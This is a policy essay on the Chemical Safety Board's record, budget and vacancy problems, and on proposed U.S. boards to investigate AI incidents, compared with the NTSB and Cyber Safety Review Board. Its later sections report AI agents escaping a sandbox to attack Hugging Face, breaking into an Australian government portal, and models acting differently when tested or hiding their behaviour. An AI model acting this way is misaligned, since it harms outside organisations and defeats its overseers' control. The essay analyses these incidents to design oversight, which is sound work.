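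Even the successes vary greatly in size. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* defines "Closed - Acceptable Action" as meaning that the recipient has finished and that its action meets the Board's objectives. International Molasses Corporation earned this status by adding information about decomposition to its safety data sheets for invert sugar, a syrup. This was worth doing, but it counts as much in the total of successes as a new national rule on reactive chemicals would. A company can change a data sheet in a few weeks and has little reason to refuse, so the total will tend to be higher when the Board asks for small changes.

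The Board may also accept an alternative to what it recommended. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reported that the Board closed five recommendations on one day in September 2025 because it judged that the recipients had taken acceptable alternative action. Two of those recommendations went to Didion Milling, whose Wisconsin plant exploded in 2017. An alternative can be as good as the original, or better, since the company knows its own plant. But the Board decides what is acceptable, and it has an interest in closing old cases.

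Researchers could better measure a recommendation's effect by comparing accident rates at sites that adopted it with rates at similar sites that did not. Because these accidents are so rare, the comparison would require data from many sites over many years, and the Board's status records were not designed for that purpose.

### The backlog and the chair

Some of the Board's problems were internal. In 2013 the EPA Inspector General, who also audits the Board, found that the Board was not finishing investigations on time. Experienced investigators had left, and the Board kept taking on new cases before it had finished old ones.

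In a June 2014 report on the agency, Republican staff in the House of Representatives accused Moure-Eraso of retaliating against whistleblowers, shutting other members out of decisions and driving investigators away. He disputed this and blamed the delays on a small staff with too much to do. A report by political opponents deserves some suspicion, but Beth Rosenberg, an Obama appointee, had already resigned from the Board and told Congress that its atmosphere was poisonous. The split over the safety case at Richmond happened during this conflict.

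At a late-night meeting in January 2015, two of the Board's three members voted to give the chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, more control over the agency and to close three old investigations without full reports. Members of both parties in Congress then called on him to resign. He did so that March, about three months before his term ended.

The five-member design was meant to prevent one person from dominating the Board's findings. But the chair ran the staff and the budget, so a member who disagreed could do little except vote against a report. The law also had no remedy for empty seats. The Board has not had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA. AIHA's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022) reports that Katherine Lemos was the only member from May 2020 to February 2022.

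Lemos and the agency's lawyers maintained that one member could be a quorum. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* reported that the Inspector General thought the regulation unclear. He argued that even if the arrangement was lawful, it gave one person too much work and left nobody to check it.

The backlog grew during these years even though the Board had unspent money. In fiscal 2021 it had a budget of $12 million and net spending of just under $10 million, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency was short of staff, and more money alone would not have fixed that. After new members arrived, the Inspector General told the Board to plan for replacing staff quickly and to clarify how it reviewed reports. The two new members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, agreed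 that "there is much work to be done", according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. Another Inspector General report described infighting among the remaining decision-makers, according to a press account excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Lemos left in July 2022 and Owens took over. By December 2023 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had cleared its backlog, some of which dated from 2016. Over three years it issued 22 reports on 24 incidents, with 161 recommendations, more than in any earlier period of that length. It did this with two or three members, which is fairly strong evidence that the vacancies were not the main cause of the delays, and competent management seems to have mattered more.

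The Board is still tiny. It had 42 full-time staff at the end of fiscal 2025 and opened six investigations that year. A federal hiring freeze then kept it from filling technical and supervisory posts.

### The attempts to abolish the Board

President Trump asked Congress to eliminate the Board in every budget of his first term and again for fiscal 2026. Congress refused each time. For 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The $14 million is only slightly more than the Board requested for fiscal 2000, when a dollar bought far more.

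The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* again requests $0. The Board must submit the President's figure, and the document's only explanation is that the administration plans to "streamline functions across government". *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports a fuller explanation from the White House budget office. The office said that the Board duplicates powers that belong to EPA and OSHA, and called it "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the President's control of the executive branch.

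The claim that the Board is redundant is partly right, since the Board, EPA and OSHA may all send people to the same explosion. But EPA and OSHA go mainly to enforce their rules, and the Board's staff replied that theirs is the only federal agency that investigates chemical disasters. The Clinton administration also called the Board redundant in the 1990s, and its alternative worked slowly. Many of the companies that the Board investigates want to keep it, and TribLive reported widespread support from chemical firms, trade groups and unions.

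Owens has also argued that the agency "more than pays for itself" by preventing accidents, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more 'terrific work'* reported. This is hard to check because nobody can observe accidents that did not happen, but the Board would not need to prevent many to cover its budget. The incidents in the fourth volume of its company reports did an average of at least $77 million in damage each, so preventing one of that size every five years would be enough.

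The constitutional objection is more serious, because it would apply to any agency built this way. The law restricts the President's power to dismiss Board members, but the White House holds that the President must be able to control everyone who exercises executive power. One reply is that the Board exercises very little executive power. It can demand evidence, but it cannot punish anyone or (apart from accident reporting) write rules. Another reply is that the objection, even if correct, does not justify abolishing the Board. When the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020, it left the bureau in place. Congress or a court could likewise let the President dismiss members at will and keep the Board. That would make the Board somewhat less independent, since members who criticised the administration's regulators could lose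 their jobs. But the President already has considerable influence over the Board through appointments, and Trump has left three seats empty.

### Longview

The request for zero funding was before Congress when a storage tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026. The failure released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot and caustic liquid used to make pulp, and killed 11 employees. The Board's investigators arrived the next day.

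The Board's update of 28 August, reproduced in PaperAge's *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026), resembles the account of the corroded pipe at Richmond. In July 2025 an inspection contractor found that large parts of the tank's steel shell were thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor called the tank "[n]ot fit for continued service" without repairs and warned of a high likelihood of failure. Two more inspections, in October 2025 and February 2026, again found the shell too thin. The company neither repaired the tank nor took it out of service. The update does not give the reason, which a root-cause investigation has to find.

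Sherwood reported that the Board's investigations generally take six to 18 months, so money that ran out at the end of September could have stopped this one halfway. The House Appropriations Committee's draft bill gave the Board $8 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview in Congress, sits on the committee, and on 3 June it adopted her amendment to restore the Board's funding to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). It probably helped that 11 people had just died in her district, and an agency whose budget depends on such accidents is not secure.

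Both chambers also passed stopgap bills to keep agencies at their 2026 funding levels after 1 October. Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) gives the end dates as 4 December in the House version and 11 December in the Senate's. The House Appropriations Committee later announced that a bill averting an October shutdown had gone to the President. The Board has therefore probably been running on about $14 million a year, under funding that Congress has to renew in December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own full-year bill on 12 November, and the two chambers still had to agree on the Board's final amount.

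Membership may prove the more urgent problem. In November 2026 the Chemical Safety Board still listed only two members, Owens and Johnson. The third, Catherine Sandoval, left in July 2025 to return to teaching law, more than two years before her term was due to end, according to E&E News' *Chemical safety board member quits term early*. Two members can still do business, because the Board's regulations lower the quorum when fewer than three are in office. But EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) says that the Board takes no action if the two members' votes are tied, and that a single member may not approve investigation reports or recommendations.

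Johnson's five-year term began in February 2022 and ends in February 2027. Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* reports that Owens's term ends then too, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chairperson Steve Owens* page says he began a five-year term as chair in January 2023. Either way, the Board will soon have at most one member unless the Senate confirms a new one. Even with full funding, the staff could finish the Longview investigation and have nobody able to approve the report.

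## Proposals for an AI incident investigator, and which board they should copy

Proposals for an AI investigator predate the incidents that brought the idea to Congress. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) called for an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. Most of the paper is about how anyone would learn of an incident. In 2023 the main records were two public databases that gathered press reports and classified harm in different ways. One, the AI Incident Database, covered 547 incidents by that September. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) relied on the press in much the same way before it had a reporting rule.

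Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced figures that nobody could compare. They therefore proposed legally requiring companies to report certain AI incidents, and using voluntary reports and reports from the public to catch others. In a 2025 follow-up, they listed the facts a mandatory report should contain.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes something much closer to a regulator. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), a company would write a "national security case", a variant of the safety case that the CSB's staff wanted for refineries. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident,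 even if nobody had been hurt. The company would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then contain the damage, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its procedures.

Nobody could ignore this agency's findings the way OSHA ignored the CSB's findings on reactive chemicals. But the agency would investigate failures that its own earlier orders might have allowed. That conflict of interest led the Senate committee to separate investigation from regulation in 1990.

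Neither paper studies the chemical industry. Dixon and Frase looked at health care, transport and cybersecurity, and took their example of investigation boards from transport. Ortega looked at nuclear power, aviation and biological research, and named the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model.

### The bills of 2026

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the President would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, with Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to one party, a limit that also applies to the NTSB but is absent from the CSB's law. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. It would employ engineers,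 malware analysts and forensic experts, work separately from regulators, and assign no legal fault.

The bill covers much less than Dixon and Frase had in mind. The board would review hacks by AI agents (systems that take actions on a computer by themselves) when the hacks affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. One of Dixon and Frase's examples was a chatbot that an eating disorder charity withdrew after it reportedly gave harmful advice. Markey's board would have no obvious reason to review that incident.

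In November, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a separate cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A bill with Republican support has better prospects than Markey's, if only because the White House opposes AI regulation.

Other bills would give the government different powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers build a way to shut a model down immediately. Regulators could slow a model, restrict access to it or order a complete shutdown, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
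- The AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, as Rep. Moran's office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* explains.
- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
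- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would put an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) has the institute's director choose at least some of the members, so this board would lack the independence that Congress gave the CSB.

An investigator could use these reports and audits, but it should not also have the power to shut models down. An official deciding whether to stop a dangerous model may have to act within the hour on poor information. Finding out why the model became dangerous takes months, and the official who gave the order would have a stake in the answer. Engineers would also be less candid with an investigator who could shut down their product.

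### Why the NTSB has more influence

Congress modeled the CSB on the NTSB, so the two boards have similar designs, but they differ in their powers, their size and the industries they deal with.

| | CSB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Serious chemical releases; in practice it picks a few | Every civil aviation accident, plus selected accidents in other transport |
| Control of the site | Right of entry, but no priority over a criminal investigation | Priority over other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General decides that the accident may have been a deliberate crime |
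| Role of companies | Supply evidence and witnesses | May join as parties and help establish the facts, but not the cause |
| Regulators' duty to reply | EPA and Labor Department, within 180 days | Transportation Department, within 90 days |
| Staff | 42 (end of fiscal 2025) | About 400 |
| Annual budget | $14 million (fiscal 2026) | About $140 million (fiscal 2024) |
| Recommendations | 88 per cent closed, which can include rejections | Recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent, by the NTSB's own count |

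The percentages in the last row measure different things, so they do not show which board persuades more people. Individual cases give a better comparison. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flammable vapour from building up in aircraft fuel tanks. The FAA did not require this until 2008. That was slow, but OSHA had still not proposed a rule on reactive chemicals 22 years after the CSB asked for one.

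Some of the NTSB's advantage comes from its powers. The CSB lost access to evidence at West, Texas, because of a criminal investigation, whereas the NTSB would normally keep control of a transport accident investigation until the Attorney General had decided whether a crime was involved. The NTSB also has about ten times the CSB's staff and budget.

But much of the advantage comes from aviation. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and licenses pilots and airlines, so one agency can turn a recommendation into a condition of flying. The CSB has to persuade two federal regulators, many states and thousands of companies. Chemical plants also differ from one another, whereas thousands of aircraft may share the part that failed.

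In road safety, the NTSB's prestige and budget have not made up for the lack of a single regulator with the power to act. The board has to deal with 50 state legislatures instead. In 2013 it asked them to lower the blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent, and by 2025 only Utah had done so.

The NTSB doesn't always get its way in aviation either. It made 50 recommendations after an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that their bill on the accident would leave out many of them, including a requirement for equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The board could not order any changes, but the bill's sponsors responded to its objections by meeting with it over several weeks and revising the text, as a March statement from the NTSB (2026) describes.

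AI resembles aviation in that a few companies build the most advanced models and millions of people use copies of the same one, so a finding about one model can apply wherever that model is used. However, no federal agency certifies frontier models as the FAA certifies aircraft. Even an AI board with all of the NTSB's powers could therefore see its recommendations go unadopted, as some of the CSB's recommendations to OSHA have. There is still reason to copy the NTSB's powers over evidence, an area where the CSB has been weak, but not to expect the NTSB's results.

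### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board for computer security. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate complex cybersecurity failures and recommend improvements, according to DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Its part-time members came from government and the security industry, and it had no subpoena power.

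The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but it could still criticise companies bluntly. In 2024 it reported on hackers linked to China who had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and it judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review. A board without subpoenas depends on that cooperation, and a company may refuse even when the law requires it to cooperate, as Transocean did after Deepwater Horizon.

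DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in statute and let it open a review by a two-thirds vote of its members, without waiting for the President or the Secretary. Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and the board did not publish a report on those intrusions.

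President Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to eliminate the CSB, which still exists because only Congress can repeal the law behind it. That is reason enough to establish an AI incident investigator by statute, but the statute's details also matter. An NTSB member whose term has ended may stay until a successor arrives. The CSB's law has no such provision, so the Board could soon have one member or none. Fixed terms also protect members less than they appear to, since Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025.

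### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines during an internal test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). An agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from real systems. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

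OpenAI reviewed the attack with Hugging Face and promised to keep sharing what they found. This was better than an entirely internal review because Hugging Face, the victim, could check OpenAI's account against its own records. But OpenAI held the evidence about how it had set up the test and who had approved it. Johnson notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely control the investigation and public reporting of these incidents. The companies give some access to outside groups that study AI risks, such as METR and Redwood Research, but they set the scope, terms and timing.

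A company's own review can be honest but incomplete. BP's investigators correctly found that the crew at Texas City had ignored the start-up procedure, but only the CSB explained why. OpenAI's review could likewise be accurate about how an agent escaped a sandbox but explain little about why the company had relied on it.

#### Getting the report

Nobody died or went to hospital, so the CSB's reporting rule would have covered this incident only if it did at least $1 million of property damage. An AI rule would need its own trigger, such as a model gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission. Markey's bill, as Johnson describes it, might not cover the attack either, because Hugging Face is not a federal system and may not count as critical infrastructure. The board could perhaps investigate it as a weakness in the AI supply chain. Ortega's regime covers models after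 public release, so it could also have missed an internal test, though Ortega suggests that companies could write the same kind of case for internal use.

In a second incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. A 24-hour rule would have brought the notification forward by at least nine days, and a designated contact would also have helped, but neither would have made OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner. Unlike a refinery explosion, a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed for weeks.

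#### Keeping the evidence

Some people object that AI incidents have no site to secure and no clear boundary. The objection is partly true of harm that builds up over many decisions, such as a hiring system that treats one group unfairly, but a board can study such cases together, as the CSB did with reactive chemicals. The Hugging Face attack was a more ordinary event, with a start, a target, a test environment and computers at both ends that should have recorded what happened.

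Those records are difficult to keep because companies may overwrite logs and replace models within months. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, including telemetry (automatic records of what a system did) and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Investigators would also need the test instructions, the tools the agents could use and the sandbox settings.

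With all of that, the investigators could run the accident again, which was impossible at Texas City. If the models attacked in 40 of 100 repeats, they could change one condition at a time and see whether the number fell. They would have to be careful, because the outside systems would have changed and models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

#### Demanding answers

Subpoenas would let investigators see internal messages and question employees under oath. The useful questions would be who knew the sandbox could fail, whether anyone had proposed a stronger one, and what the company had decided about cost or delay. The CSB asked Chevron similar questions about its corroded pipe.

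Developers would object that the models are trade secrets, and parts of some cases may be classified. The CSB already lets companies ask it to keep commercially damaging records confidential, and an AI board could inspect model weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The NTSB has investigated a collision that involved a military helicopter. Investigators should have access even when an attack method has to be left out of the published report.

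Ortega would give the investigating agency extensive access to a model's outputs and some access to its internal workings, but warns that current tools cannot reliably show why a model produced a particular output. Investigators may therefore be unable to explain a model's behavior the way a chemical report explains a reaction. They could still explain why the company had put the model in a position to do damage, and most of the root causes at Texas City were of that kind.

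The objection that most of the experts work for the developers is harder to answer. The CSB had the same problem in 1998 and hired a research contractor for its first case. An AI board could hire groups like METR on its own terms instead of the developers', but it would struggle to match the developers' salaries.

The NTSB's party system is another way to get expertise. OpenAI and Hugging Face would both lend engineers to establish the facts, and each could challenge the other, but only the board's staff would decide the cause. Parties must also leave announcements about the investigation to the board. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company published its own version of events. The system is weaker when one company has nearly all the relevant knowledge, because nobody else in the investigation can tell what it has left out, so the board would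 then also need subpoena power.

#### Publishing the findings

The CSB publishes its conclusions without asking the company's permission. OpenAI's rivals run similar tests, so they could directly use an independent account of how this one failed.

CSB investigations generally take six to 18 months, and by then an AI developer may have retired the models in question. An AI board would therefore have to publish early warnings, as the CSB did with its urgent recommendation to BP. The final report would still be useful if the cause lay in how the company tested its models, since a company can keep the same testing practices through several generations of models.

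#### Who would have to reply

The CSB's design helps least here because its law requires EPA and the Secretary of Labor to answer recommendations, and AI has no equivalent regulator. Congress disagrees about whether AI needs one. In early December, House Democrats wanted new security requirements for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

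A board could start without a regulator, because it could send its recommendations directly to the companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of chemical plants, so a recommendation that a few of them accepted would cover most of the field. Congress could require each company to reply publicly within a fixed time and to give reasons for any refusal, which the CSB's law does not require of companies. Congress could also name the Commerce Department as the recipient of recommendations about federal policy. A company could still refuse a recommendation, and without a regulator nobody could overrule it.

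#### Harm that nobody can reverse

The most serious objection is that some AI accidents could be so bad that investigating them afterwards would be pointless. A board can't help prevent the first such accident if no smaller one comes before it. But large accidents often follow smaller ones with the same causes, as the explosion at Texas City did. The attack on Hugging Face may be a warning of a larger accident, since an agent that escapes a sandbox could do far more damage somewhere else.

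Near misses should therefore be a large part of an AI board's work, whereas the CSB spends most of its time on accidents that have already killed people. But a model that could hide its behaviour might cause an accident without any warning that anyone noticed. Preventing such an accident would depend on audits before release and on someone being able to shut the model down.
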